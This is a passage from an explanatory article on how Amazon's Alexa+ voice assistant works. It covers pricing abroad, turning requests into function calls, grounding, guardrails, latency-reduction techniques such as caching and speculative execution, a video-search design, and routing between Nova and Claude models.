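Amazon has used much the same terms abroad, including Alexa+ in Prime and charging everyone else separately. Alexa+ reached the United Kingdom in March 2026 and Australia later, according to TechRadar, and the browser version reached the UK in July (Wilmot, 2026, *Alexa.com is officially live in the UK*). Canada followed the US pattern most closely. Amazon opened Alexa+ to the whole country in June, free with Prime or for C$27.99 a month plus tax, and began making it free on compatible Fire TV devices on December 3 (Quintet, 2026, *Alexa+ Is Now Free on Fire TV in Canada, No Prime Needed*). In Germany the separate price appears to be €22.99, judging by the headline of an ifun.de article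 (Ben, 2026, *Amazon verschenkt Alexa+ an Fire-TV-Besitzer*). Japan got a free early-access version on October 29, after which Alexa+ will cost 3,000 yen a month, or nothing extra with Prime (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*). Prime members can still face increases in the price of Prime itself, which rose in Australia from A$79 to A$99 a year (Information Age, 2026, *Amazon hikes annual Prime membership from $79 to $99*).

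## How does Alexa+ turn a spoken request into an action?

Rupanagudi, the Alexa product leader, has a dog called Daisy, and someone comes by to feed her while the family is at work. Rupanagudi pointed a Ring camera at the food bowl and asked Alexa+ to "let me know if Daisy is not fed by noon every day". Alexa+ now sends a notification on any day when nobody comes. The original Alexa could have given a reminder at noon, but someone would still have had to check the camera.

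Rupanagudi and the engineer Luu Tran used this request to explain Alexa+ in their talk at the AWS conference in December 2025. Kazuya posted two automatic transcripts of the talk, which differ in places. The camera points towards the "food bowl" in one and the "football field" in the other. Both give the same account of how the system handles the request, and Amazon's 2026 documentation for outside developers describes similar steps for booking hotels and restaurants.

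### From sound to a prompt

Much as before, speech recognition in Amazon's data centres first turns the audio into text. Alexa+ also takes account of how people sound, according to Daniel Rausch. In a podcast interview, Automated's *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026), he described anxiously checking a baseball score and Alexa+ telling him in an excited voice that the Red Sox had won.

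The request about Daisy leaves out most of what the system needs, including that Daisy is a dog, what she looks like, and that a camera covers the spot where she eats. The software has to find these facts and add them to the prompt, which is all the text the model receives for one request. Much of the prompt is the same every time, such as the description of Alexa, the kinds of requests to expect and the list of available experts. The rest changes with the household and the conversation, and can include the devices in the home and what the user said earlier.

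These facts can also help a language model correct transcription mistakes. If the speech recogniser writes "Maisie" but the prompt mentions a dog called Daisy, the model has a fair chance of working out the right name.

### Choosing an expert, a function and its values

The model then has to pick an expert, which Amazon says contains instructions as well as functions. Tran said the notification, reminder or calendar expert might handle Daisy's request, which involves an alert, a time of day and a daily schedule. Tran thought this was probably the hardest and most important choice, since a mistake is very difficult to recover from. For example, if the model picked the calendar expert, it could create a perfect daily entry for noon, but Alexa+ wouldn't monitor the bowl.

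Services from outside companies make the choice even harder. By default, though, the model doesn't have to choose among them, because customers have to name the add-on they want, as in "Alexa, book me a hotel next week in Portland with [add-on name]". In All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, called the same pattern on the original Alexa "unnatural". Customers can leave out the name only if the add-on passes a stricter quality test or belongs to a category such as ride booking, according to Amazon's *Alexa+ MCP Design Guide*. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools.)

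Each expert offers several functions, so the model next chooses one, such as the function that creates a reminder, and fills in its values. The first column below lists the values a reminder needs, according to Tran. The second column is a reconstruction, because Amazon has not published the function call for Daisy.

| Value | What it would be for Daisy |
|---|---|
| When to send the alert | Noon |
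| Condition | The camera has not shown Daisy eating that day |
| Frequency | Every day |
| Recipient | Rupanagudi |
| Message | Something like "Daisy hasn't been fed yet" |

Amazon's *Alexa+ MCP Client and App Lifecycle* shows a complete call for a hotel search. Alexa+ calls a function named "search_hotels" and supplies Seattle as the destination, April 18 and 19, 2026 as the dates, and two adults as the guests. Before a call like this, the software searches the conversation for functions it has already used, extracts details such as times, and uses them to write a shorter prompt that guides the model's choice.

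When a request lacks a detail that Alexa+ cannot find in the context, Alexa+ asks for it. Amazon's *Functional Requirements*, the rules an add-on must meet for certification, give the example of someone who asks for a table for four without naming a day. The right response is to ask "What date would you like?" rather than guess. If the person later says "Actually, make it Saturday", only the date should change.

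### Carrying out the request and replying

Once the model has filled in the function's details, ordinary code runs the function. For most requests, such as turning on a lamp, little work remains after that. Daisy's request creates a job that runs every day, but Alexa+ still has to acknowledge the request within a couple of seconds.

Neither Rupanagudi nor Tran explained which part of the system analyzes the video. AWS describes a platform called Omnisense that combines signals from different sensors and can, for example, send an alert if the garage door is unlocked after 10 p.m. Omnisense probably generates Daisy's alert too, though the talk doesn't mention the platform.

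An alert that something did not happen is unusually easy to get wrong. If Daisy eats outside the camera's view, the software detects no dog eating and sends an alert, so the family makes an unnecessary phone call. If it mistakes Daisy sniffing an empty bowl for eating, it sends no alert and the dog goes hungry. Even if the software classified the video correctly on 98 percent of days, a hypothetical figure, it would have about a 55 percent chance of going 30 days without a mistake.

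Alexa+ composes its reply from the data that the function returns. Outside developers cannot write the reply themselves, so its quality depends largely on their data. For example, if a hotel service returns the dates still available, Alexa+ can suggest them, but if it returns "Something went wrong", Alexa+ has nothing useful to tell the user. Rausch told Automated that Amazon's team had an early rule of "no dead ends", meaning that when Alexa+ cannot do something, it should at least explain what is possible.

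### Why small errors add up

Each request depends on several choices in a row, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. Suppose, for illustration, that the model picks the right expert, the right function and the right values 98 percent of the time each, and that a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. It would then get all three right about 94 percent of the time (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98).

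Alexa+ can also chain actions together. Amazon's example is booking lunch at a restaurant and then texting the plan to a friend. That takes six choices. If each choice is right 98 percent of the time, the whole request succeeds about 89 percent of the time. For the whole request to succeed 99 percent of the time, each choice would have to be right about 99.8 percent of the time.

Counting the values as one choice is generous, since Daisy's reminder needs five. If each value were a separate choice, there would be seven choices in all, and her request would succeed only about 87 percent of the time. But an oddly worded request is likely to cause several mistakes at once, so fewer requests fail than the multiplication gives. Alexa+ can also repair some mistakes by asking a question.

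Amazon has not published error rates for any of these choices, so outsiders can't use real numbers in the calculation. In the talk, Tran came closest to giving one when recalling how excited the team was to first get the system working "more often than not". This probably means that the early version succeeded in just over half of attempts, though the punctuation of the automatic transcript leaves that uncertain. Tran added that most of the work turned out to be still ahead.

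Compounding cannot explain all the failures. *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (The Star, 2025) reports that Alexa+ set three kitchen timers, for 15, 25 and 45 minutes, from a single sentence. It then ignored a request to cancel an alarm, which the old Alexa had handled hundreds of times. The timers required more choices, so compounding alone would have made them the harder request.

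One remedy is to give the model fewer choices. Amazon's engineers combined sequences of small functions into larger ones, and the company now advises outside developers to do the same. If a customer wants a pet-friendly hotel in Austin that has parking and costs less than $150 on certain dates, Amazon recommends a single function that accepts all the conditions instead of separate functions to list destinations, list hotels and filter them. The model still has to fill in every value, but it no longer has to choose three functions in the right order.

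### What the engineers learned about the prompt

At first, the team improved accuracy by adding examples to the prompt, each pairing something a customer might say with the correct function call. This was reasonable with the weaker models of the time. *New developer tools to build LLM-powered experiences with Alexa* (2023) shows that Amazon was also asking outside developers for examples of when to call their functions.

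Whenever the engineers found a bug, they added another example to fix it, and after a while accuracy began to fall. Tran gave several reasons. A model can follow an example too closely and apply it where it doesn't belong. Too much text, especially irrelevant text, makes a model more likely to overlook what matters. The fixes could also contradict each other. A hypothetical example that sends "let me know when the pasta is done" to a timer expert would fix a cooking bug, but it might also lead the model to send "let me know if Daisy is not fed" there, because both requests begin with "let me know". The team ended up removing many of its examples.

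Facts about the household caused a similar problem. The model needs a list of the lights in the home to turn on the right one, but the same list made it less accurate when a customer asked for music. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, because a fix in one area caused trouble in another. Engineers use the term "context engineering" for deciding what to include in the prompt.

The talk leaves a circular problem unresolved. The software should include the list of lights only if the request concerns lights, but it relies on the model to determine what the request concerns. Picking the expert before loading the details would help with lamps and music. It works less well for the Daisy request, because the system may need to know about the dog and the camera to recognize that a calendar entry isn't enough. Amazon has not said how much household context the model receives before it picks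 an expert.

Redesigning the functions so that their purpose was obvious helped more than adding instructions. Tran said that a function called "create reminder" does not need a line in the prompt telling the model to use it for creating reminders, and that such a line lowers accuracy. Amazon also tells developers to name functions after what the customer wants, such as "book_restaurant" rather than "post_reservation", and "search_available_flights" rather than "get_inventory".

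The same guide also seems to contradict Tran. Its example of a good description, for a function called "search_hotels", begins "Use this tool when a customer is searching for hotels", which is the kind of obvious instruction that Tran's team removed. Perhaps newer models tolerate such instructions better. A more likely explanation is that the description also lists what the function returns and says that a different function handles booking. Such boundaries matter more when many companies offer similar services, because a model that finds two suitable functions may call the wrong one or both.

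Errors can also occur when a service's description lists features that the service does not support. Suppose a hotel service lists a "pet-friendly" filter that its servers ignore. The model will fill in the filter, get back hotels whether or not they take pets, and present them all as pet-friendly. Amazon's *Design Guide* warns that this produces "confidently wrong answers", and tells developers to remove any filter they have not yet built. Better models alone would not prevent this error, because the model has made every choice correctly.

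The models also gave somewhat more weight to instructions near the end of the prompt than to those near the beginning. However, a technique for saving time works best when the text that changes least, including standing instructions, comes first. The fastest order therefore puts standing instructions where they have the least influence. Tran said the team had to consider both effects when ordering the prompt, but did not describe the order it chose.

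These lessons all come from Amazon's engineers, who gave no before-and-after figures. The lessons are still fairly believable, because Tran was describing how the team's own fixes had made the product worse, and companies don't usually invent failures of their own to present at a conference.

### Tying answers to facts

Grounding, which supplies the model with facts, is the main defence against invented answers. In the home, those facts are mostly about devices. Tran gave the example of a household with five speakers where the model makes up 67 speakers and tries to play music on one that doesn't exist. The model treats the music as playing, but the user hears nothing.

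For questions about the wider world, Alexa+ uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant material and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. Without this step, the model could not know last night's score, because its training data ends on an earlier date. In Engadget's *Amazon's generative AI vision for Alexa is appealing, but unproven*, Rausch said that language models are "not the only thing answering the question". Answers also draw on Amazon's own databases of facts, internet sources and material from publishers that have agreements with Amazon. The model reaches this material through what Rausch called "information experts", according to TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*. A factual answer therefore also depends on choosing the right expert, and a poor choice could leave the model with only its training data to answer from.

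When Amazon presented Alexa+ in February 2025, its technical post listed news partners including the Associated Press, Reuters, The Washington Post, Time, Forbes, Politico, USA Today, Condé Nast, Hearst, Vox and more than 200 other outlets. Digiday reported that the earlier Alexa had also used news from organisations such as Reuters and the Associated Press, but not in real time.

The New York Times signed its own agreement with Amazon in May 2025. According to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025), the deal lets Amazon use summaries and short excerpts of Times articles in real-time answers from products including Alexa, and train its models on the articles. An excerpt in the prompt can supply the facts for an answer about this morning's news, whereas training changes the model more generally and the information it provides soon goes out of date. Digiday found the announcement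 unclear on whether Alexa+ would use Times articles, but by February 2026 Amazon was naming the newspaper among the sources for Alexa+'s answers.

Alexa+ can give a bad answer even from good sources if the model summarises them incorrectly. MediaPost's *Conde Nast And Other Publishers To Leverage Amazon's New Alexa+* reported that Alexa+ can link back to the original article, at least for Condé Nast's publications. Users can tap that link on a phone, but not on a speaker without a screen.

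Grounding has failed for facts about both the home and the wider world. Futurism reports that Alexa+ told Pattison Tuohy, The Verge's smart home reviewer, that a two-day ticket to the Dollywood theme park cost $42 a day, when the real price was $122 for both days. It also told her that it couldn't make coffee, although it was connected to her Bosch coffee maker. Outsiders can't tell whether the prompt lacked the right facts or the model failed to use them.

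### Reliable lights and varied conversation

A language model may give two different answers to the same prompt. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, choosing likelier tokens more often. This keeps conversation from becoming repetitive, but a request to turn on a light should produce the same action every time. Engineers can reduce the randomness, although a slight change in the prompt may still change the result.

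The original Alexa was predictable even in its jokes, which came from a database of jokes and responses that comedy writers had helped to build. Engineers first tuned Alexa+ for accuracy and speed, but found that this was making it robotic, so they deliberately put some of the variety back. "Turn on the lights" should do the same thing every time, but "Alexa, I'm bored" might lead to the reply "Hi, bored. I'm Alexa," an offer of music, or a return to an earlier chat about holidays.

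Tran credited context engineering with getting this balance right, but did not say whether the team also uses different settings for different kinds of request. It would be sensible to let the wording of a reply vary but keep the action consistent, so that Alexa+ might say "Done" or "There you go" but would turn on the same lamp. Amazon's four personality styles, called Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy, appear to work this way, since Amazon says they change the assistant's tone and not what it can do. Rausch told Automated that over 90 percent of customers keep the style they pick.

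It is not always clear what action a remark calls for, if any. "I'm bored" can reasonably lead to different actions, and "it's dark in here" may be a request for light or just a remark about the weather. An assistant would be irritating if it treated every remark as a command, but waiting for explicit commands would make it work like the old Alexa.

Pattison Tuohy doubts that the two aims are compatible. People want predictability when controlling their homes, but "LLMs aren't designed to be predictable," she wrote in a passage quoted by Futurism. This is a fair description of a language model on its own, though a weaker objection to Alexa+ as a whole, because ordinary code carries out the actions and Amazon does not have to send every command to a language model. Tran called using one for "Alexa, stop" overkill. Even with this design, Pattison Tuohy could not get Alexa+ to control her bathroom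 fan properly.

### Safety checks

Amazon's engineers do not rely only on instructing the models to behave safely. They also use separate checks, known as guardrails, on each model's inputs and outputs. Tran called this a "belts and suspenders" approach. According to Rausch, several of the models in Alexa+ exist to enforce such guardrails. Amazon has not published what the checks look for, how often they block something or how often they do so by mistake.

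Amazon's certification rules require an add-on to get the user's explicit confirmation before it takes a payment, cancels a booking or deletes something. On a device without a screen, the add-on must read back the details and wait for a "yes". This catches many of the errors made in the earlier choices, but it makes the conversation longer. The rules apply to outside companies' add-ons, so it isn't clear from them when Amazon's own experts ask for confirmation.

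The best outside evidence on the guardrails comes from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three voice assistants on 20 false claims about health, politics and world news. They asked each assistant whether the claim was true, asked for details as if it were true, and asked for a script that presented it as fact. Alexa+ repeated the false claim in none of its 60 attempts, ChatGPT Voice in 13 and Gemini Live in 14. ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live each complied with about half of the requests for a script.

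Leila Rouhi, an Amazon vice president, credited the company's news partners and its guardrails. The audit cannot separate their effects, because a guardrail could block a false news bulletin without using any news source. It also counts refusals as successes, so an assistant could get a perfect score by refusing every request. With only 60 attempts, a system that failed 3 percent of the time would still have about a one in six chance of a perfect score. Even so, the gap between Alexa+ and the other two is too large to be luck.

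Rausch went further in June 2026, calling Alexa "uninfluenceable" in a test by an outside authority and saying that its two rivals had been willing to change the facts at least 60 percent of the time. He did not name the test, but he probably meant NewsGuard's. If so, his figure is too high. The highest rate that Blachez and colleagues reported for either rival was 50 percent, and only for requests designed to produce falsehoods.

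## How does Alexa+ answer fast enough for speech?

Alexa+ has to choose an expert, fill in a function and check the result for safety within the second or two that people will wait for a spoken reply. Few software agents work under such a tight limit. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and found that 66 percent of the deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. Only five of the 20 systems they studied in depth needed to respond in real time. These included voice agents, for which latency was the biggest obstacle to deployment.

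A chatbot can make a delay easier to bear by displaying its answer as it writes or by showing a "thinking" message. The engineer Luu Tran pointed out in the December 2025 talk that Alexa's customers expect the lights to come on almost at once when they ask. Earlier research on voice assistants, robots and virtual humans links long waits to impatience and frustration, according to *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025).

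The language model gets only part of the available time. According to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a voice agent typically takes 150 to 300 milliseconds (ms) to detect that the person has finished and recognise the words, and another 100 to 200 ms to produce the first sound of the reply. For the agent to start speaking within about a second, the model has to produce its first token in roughly 500 ms. Amazon's limit is longer, at two seconds, but Alexa+ may have to call the model several times and wait for outside services. Three model calls of 500 ms each would take 1.5 seconds.

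Amazon's engineers worked on accuracy first. Once they had it where they wanted it, Tran said, "everything was so slow."

### Starting before the request is complete

The team began with three techniques that long predate language models. One was to make independent API calls at the same time. This doesn't help when one step needs the result of another. For example, Alexa+ can't text a friend the time of a lunch until the restaurant has confirmed it.

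Another technique was streaming, which means starting work on the first words while the person is still talking. When someone says "let me know when", Alexa+ can already start looking for an expert that handles those requests, such as the reminder expert. If the rest of the sentence calls for a different expert, the early work is wasted.

The team also used prefetching, which means loading information before anyone asks for it. As soon as the device detects the word "Alexa", the software looks up which device it is, its time zone and the owner's account, in case the user asks about the weather, but many of these lookups turn out to be unnecessary.

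These techniques helped, but the team soon exhausted them. Most of the remaining delay came from the language model itself.

### Making the model write less

A model takes far longer to write an output token than to read an input token. Tran put the difference at multiple orders of magnitude, or at least a factor of 100. A model can process all the tokens in a prompt together, but it has to write its answer one token at a time.

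Suppose a model takes 20 ms to write a token and 0.02 ms to read one. It would read a 5,000-token prompt in 100 ms, the time it takes to write five tokens. Writing a 25-token function call would take 500 ms. If the model first wrote 100 tokens of reasoning about what the customer wanted, that would add two seconds.

*LLM-based Question-Answer Framework for Sensor-driven HVAC System Interaction* (2025) found the same pattern in an assistant for heating and ventilation systems. The language model that planned the work was the slowest component, and it generally took longer when it had to write longer instructions. Ambiguous questions also slowed it down.

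Amazon therefore switched off written-out reasoning, known as chain of thought, in the version that customers use. Developers can still turn it on to find out why a model made a mistake. Tran compared leaving it on for customers to running a service with its most detailed logging on, which helps find faults but is far too slow for everyday use. Switching it off loses some accuracy, because in some cases a model is more likely to choose the right action when it writes out its reasoning. Tran didn't say how much accuracy Alexa+ lost.

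In an experiment with a different speech model, *AURAL* (2026) replaced written reasoning with latent reasoning, in which the model works through intermediate steps without putting them into words. The first token of the answer came 11.8 times sooner and the complete answer 4.7 times sooner. The recordings averaged 15 seconds, so the gain for a short command could be quite different. Amazon has not said whether Alexa+ uses latent reasoning.

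### Making the prompt quicker to read

Models process prompts quickly, but a long prompt still takes time, and much of the prompt is the same for every request. Prompt caching saves the model's internal state after it has processed the unchanging part, so the next request can start from there. Prompt caching wasn't available when work on Alexa+ began, so Amazon's engineers developed it with AWS and the companies that supplied the models. Nearly all models now come with it.

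Caching works only if the stable text comes first. A model's processing of each token depends on everything before it, so a single change makes the saved state useless from that point on. If a prompt began with the current time, the software would have to reprocess the whole prompt every minute. However, the model gives less weight to the standing instructions when they come first.

The engineers also shortened identifiers, which Tran called minification. Each device has a long, unique identifier, but short labels are enough for the model to tell the devices apart. The software can replace an identifier with something like "L1" before the model reads it, then restore the original in the model's output. Tran presented this as a way to shorten the input, but it probably saves even more time in the output, because the model can name a lamp in a function call with two tokens instead of twenty.

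Shorter identifiers also make caching more effective. If each customer's prompt for "Alexa, stop" contained a different identifier, the software could not reuse one customer's result for another. However, an abbreviation that saves tokens with one model might not save any with another, or even with a new version of the same model, because models divide text into tokens differently.

The team also shortened its instructions, sometimes by asking a language model how to express them more briefly. It kept some material out of the prompt altogether. For example, users can email Alexa+ a PDF of a child's school schedule and later ask when homework is due. Including the whole document in the prompt would add a lot of tokens, so a smaller, purpose-built model handles these questions, according to ZenML's *Transforming a Voice Assistant from Scripted Commands to Generative AI Conversation* (2025),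 a summary of the talk.

### Calling the model less often

Tran said reducing the number of model calls was "by far the most impactful" measure. The team did this mainly by merging small functions into larger ones, which also gave the model fewer chances to choose wrongly.

The hotel search in Amazon's guide for developers shows how combining functions saves time. With separate functions to list destinations, list hotels and filter them, the model has to wait for each result before choosing the next function. If each of the three choices took 500 ms and each function 150 ms, the search would take 1,950 ms. A single function that accepts all the conditions needs only one choice. Even if the model took 700 ms to write the longer call and the function took 250 ms, the search would take 950 ms.

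Engineers have to rebuild the functions to merge them, and a merged function suits only the combinations of steps that its designers expected. The original Alexa had a similar weakness, but it is milder in Alexa+ because people can still phrase the request however they like.

Amazon also fine-tuned its suppliers' models on the kinds of requests Alexa receives, which let them respond faster. The system can skip the language model for commands such as "Alexa, stop".

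### Acting on a guess

Alexa+ can also save time through speculative execution. The software sends the same request to a small, fast model and a large, more accurate one, then begins calling the functions that the small model chose without waiting for the large model. If the large model makes the same choice, the call has already started. Otherwise, the software discards the early result and follows the large model.

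Amazon has not published timings, so this example assumes that the small model takes 200 ms, the large model 700 ms and the API call 400 ms. With the large model alone, the request would take 1,100 ms.

| Time from the start | If the models agree | If the models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Both models start | Both models start |
| 200 ms | The small model chooses, and the API call starts | The small model chooses, and the API call starts |
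| 600 ms | The API call finishes | The API call finishes, but its result is useless |
| 700 ms | The large model confirms the choice, and Alexa+ can reply | The large model chooses differently, and a new API call starts |
| 1,100 ms | | The new call finishes, and Alexa+ can reply |

If the models agree on 80 percent of requests, the mean time is 0.8 × 700 + 0.2 × 1,100 = 780 ms, which is 320 ms less than using the large model alone. Despite the lower mean, one request in five still takes the full 1,100 ms.

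When the two models agree, the time saved is the length of the API call or the small model's lead over the large one, whichever is shorter. In this example the call takes 400 ms and the lead is 500 ms, so agreement saves 400 ms, and a faster small model would not save any more time. A more accurate small model would be better. Even if it took 300 ms, the API call would still finish just as the large model answered, and agreement on 90 percent of requests would reduce the mean time to 740 ms.

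The early call has to be harmless, because it will sometimes be wrong. Tran said the functions should be idempotent, free of unintended side effects, or possible to undo. An idempotent function has the same effect whether it runs once or several times, which isn't much protection against a wrong call. Switching on the bedroom lamp is idempotent, but it is still a mistake if the person wanted the kitchen lamp. The software could switch the bedroom lamp off as soon as the large model produced a different call, but anyone in the bedroom would see it flash.

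Looking up a weather forecast early is safe because users won't notice if Alexa+ never reads it out. Speculation therefore probably helps more with questions and searches than with actions. For an action, the software could still prepare early, for example by finding a lamp in the user's account, and then wait for the large model before switching it on.

Speculation also costs more, because both models run on every request and Amazon pays for the large model even when the small one was right. Tran acknowledged that running models in parallel uses up capacity and graphics processors.

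### Video search and how hard a request looks

Mehta, Joshi and Sivashunmugam (2026), in *From Demo to Production*, describe a way to speculate with less computation. The three Amazon engineers worked on Alexa+'s film and series search for Fire TV and Echo Show. They argue that users' tolerance for delay and imperfect results depends on how hard they think a request is. Someone who asks for a film by name considers the request trivial and expects the right film at once. Someone who asks for "movies for date-night" will wait longer and be less strict about the results.

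The system therefore first makes a quick estimate of how hard the request is. Small models label parts of the request, such as a title, a person or a genre, and the software checks whether the labels match fields in its catalogue. If they do, an ordinary database search can probably answer the request. Mehta and colleagues say such searches take 200 to 300 ms, cost several orders of magnitude less than using an LLM, and return equally relevant results.

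The estimate can be wrong. For example, "new Dean Potter documentary" looks like an easy search for a person, a genre and a recent date, but Potter is the film's subject, not a cast member, and the catalogue doesn't record subjects.

For this reason, every request also starts a second search, which looks for films similar in meaning to the request instead of matching fields. If the catalogue search produces a confident result, the software discards the second search's results. Otherwise, they are ready to use. When the request needs an LLM, the same results go into its prompt, so the model chooses among films in the Fire TV catalogue and can't invent titles. The second search uses very little compute compared with an LLM, and an unused list of films does no harm, so this design avoids both main drawbacks of speculating with two models.

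When demand is high and the LLM is overloaded or slow, viewers get these same results from the simpler search instead. Mehta and colleagues say this adds no latency, which can be true only if the software doesn't first wait for the LLM. They mention timeouts but not how long they last. This fallback also seems to conflict with their rule that responses may get slower under pressure but not less relevant, because it gives up the LLM's answer to save time. The rule makes more sense if it sets a minimum standard of relevance and lets quality vary above it.

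The engineers tested the design against an earlier version of the Alexa+ search that they had optimised for speed. They gave the top five results of each search a score from 0 to 1, using a measure called nDCG@5, which is higher when the most relevant titles come first. A language model judged the relevance. On a check of 281 queries, it agreed with three human experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

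| Kind of request | Standard the engineers set | Speed-optimised version | With the second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple search by title, person or genre | Near perfect | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Words that speech recognition got wrong | Near perfect | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Title the user misremembered | Near perfect | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Search by tone or plot | Tolerant | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Request where age limits matter | No tolerance for failure | 0.60 | 0.90 |

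For title requests, the new design helped most when speech recognition had garbled the words, as in "Life is Rough" for *Life is Ruff*, and much less when the user had misremembered the title. A viewer who wants *Jurassic World Rebirth* but asks for "Jurassic Park Rebirth" may get a different, real film, and the software has no way to detect the mistake. Scores for both kinds of error are still well below "near perfect", and Mehta and colleagues consider these the failures that annoy users most.

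The largest improvement, from 0.60 to 0.90, is in suitability for children. The software removes unsuitable titles before the list reaches the language model, so the model can't recommend them. But families rarely switch to a child's profile, so the software often has to infer that a child is present from a remark such as "something to watch with my 12-year-old". If it misses the remark, the filter doesn't apply. The score measures how well the list is ordered, so 0.90 doesn't mean that one title in ten was unsuitable.

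The small models that label requests were faster and cheaper than a much larger general LLM, and about 20 percent more accurate. When the engineers repeated or rephrased the same request, the small models' labels agreed 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 94.6 percent for the LLM's. The LLM sometimes labelled "Marvel" as a title instead of a franchise, which would misroute an easy request.

The central argument about perceived difficulty is plausible but untested. Mehta and colleagues report no experiment in which people waited different lengths of time for easy-looking and hard-looking requests. Their threshold for a responsive system, 300 to 500 ms, comes from a usability textbook published in 1993. They write that users feel the slowest few percent of responses, not the average, but give no times for those responses or for requests that go to the LLM. These missing figures matter more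 as LLM requests become more common. Complex queries rose from under 1 percent of Fire TV searches to nearly 6 percent in two years.

The 200 to 300 ms probably covers only the search. With typical times for speech recognition and synthesis added, a spoken reply would begin after about 450 to 800 ms, still well within Amazon's limit.

### How fast Alexa+ is in practice

Amazon has not published response times for Alexa+ as a whole. ZenML says the team achieved responses in under two seconds, but in the talk this was a requirement, and nobody presented measurements.

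A published average would need a precise definition, because latency can be measured over different intervals. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) measured the delay from outside the system, from when the caller stopped speaking to when the real answer became audible. It reported the time to the first sound separately, because an agent can say "one second..." quickly and still take a long time to answer. Pipecat and LiveKit, two widely used toolkits for building voice agents, calculate latency over a different interval. OpenAI gives a latency of 0.8 seconds for its GPT-Live voice model without saying exactly where the measurement starts and stops.

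The independent evidence on Alexa+'s speed consists of reviewers' impressions and a few rough timings, which suggest that it was much too slow during early access and has improved since. In autumn 2025, a reviewer for The Verge, quoted by Siegler, found that some requests took up to 15 seconds. Asking for the weather or a song could take more than 10 seconds, but lights and thermostats responded fast enough. The reviewer assumed these devices responded faster because Alexa+ controlled them locally through Matter, a standard for smart home devices.

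These delays were longer than the six or seven seconds that Reuters had reported for test versions in 2024. The figures may cover different requests, so they don't show that Alexa+ had become slower. But a 10-second wait for the weather is the kind of failure that Mehta and colleagues warn about, because the request looks easy.

By the summer of 2026, The Verge's smart home reviewer had a better result. In *Google built a great smart speaker, but Gemini isn’t ready for it*, Pattison Tuohy (2026) asked in a single sentence for one room to be turned off, the thermostat set and the lights in another room turned on. Alexa+ did this in under three seconds, while Google's Gemini for Home took 10. She wrote that Alexa "used to be painfully slow" but had improved substantially. This was a single, demanding request, so it is weak evidence of how long a simple question takes. Gemini is sometimes faster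 too. In March, Gizmodo got the weather from it after a pause of two to three seconds.

Other reviewers were less satisfied with its speed that summer. Moauro (2026) tested the Italian early-access version in June for *Alexa+ alla prova* and called speed its weak point, particularly when a request required more reasoning. Two weeks later, Notebookcheck's *Alexa+, the Liar?* reported that even simple commands took longer than before on older devices. The wait was only a few seconds, but it stood out to someone used to an almost immediate response.

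Amazon told customers that its newest Echo devices would be faster, and some of Notebookcheck's readers said they were. A new speaker can't speed up a language model in a data centre, so any improvement would have to come from work done on the device, such as detecting the wake word. Nobody has published timings of the same requests on an old Echo and a new one.

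## Which models run Alexa+, and what does that cost Amazon?

When Amazon unveiled Alexa+ in February 2025, Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa, said he could not tell which model had produced a given response. VentureBeat's *Rebuilding Alexa* quoted the remark as a sign that model routing (choosing a model for each request) could be working.

Amazon has named the two families of models in Alexa+, Nova and Claude, but has not published how it divides the work between them. Most of what outsiders know comes from an official denial, leaked planning documents and reports about Amazon's contracts. These sources suggest that cost has increasingly influenced Amazon's choice of models since late 2025.

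### Why one model does not suit every request

A large model is more likely than a small one to get an unusual or complicated request right, but it is slower and costs more. Alexa+ needs a capable model for at least some of its work. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer at the time, told VentureBeat that Claude's earlier 3.0 models would have struggled to use so many tools at once. Turning on the kitchen light requires far less ability, and the user wants the result sooner.

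If a small model costs one unit per request and a large one costs five, sending 100 requests to the large model costs 500 units. Sending 80 of them to the small model instead reduces the total to 180 units, a saving of 64 percent. If the small model gets eight of those 80 requests wrong and the large model handles the second attempts, the total rises to 220 units. Amazon still spends less than half the original amount, but eight customers have to repeat themselves.

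The software also has to estimate how hard a request is before any model has worked on it, and the request's length is a poor guide. "It's dark in here" is shorter than a request for three kitchen timers but harder to interpret. Sending an easy request to a larger model only wastes money, but sending a hard one to a smaller model can turn on the wrong lamp. A cautious designer would therefore send doubtful cases to the larger model, which reduces the saving.

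In 2025, Amazon presented its routing system as a way to balance accuracy and speed, and did not mention cost. VentureBeat wrote that developers increasingly mix models to save money. Speed and low cost usually favour the same choice, because a small model is both faster and cheaper. They conflict when Amazon could get faster answers by spending more, for example by running two models at once and using the small one's answer early, as its engineers have described doing.

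### Swapping models through Bedrock

Alexa+ uses both families through Amazon Bedrock, which has a common request format, so a program can switch models by changing the model's name. Rausch called Alexa+ "model agnostic" and said it would keep evolving with the best models available on Bedrock.

Alexa+ can easily get an answer from a different model, but keeping the answers equally good takes more work. The engineers tuned their prompts by adding and removing instructions until the models chose the right functions, and another model may respond differently to the same wording. Switching models mid-conversation also means processing the earlier text again, because Claude cannot use the saved state of a prompt that Nova has processed.

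Anthropic helped with some of this. According to its *Claude and Alexa+*, Krieger led a team that worked on making full use of Claude's abilities in the assistant, and Anthropic and Amazon had worked together closely "throughout the past year". The work would therefore have begun in early 2024, some months before Reuters reported that Amazon had chosen Claude.

Neither Rausch nor Krieger would tell VentureBeat which Claude model Alexa+ used. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that same week and that it was available on Bedrock. This is weak evidence that Alexa+ used that model, because a product about to launch would more likely run on a model its engineers had already tested for months.

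### Requests that need no language model

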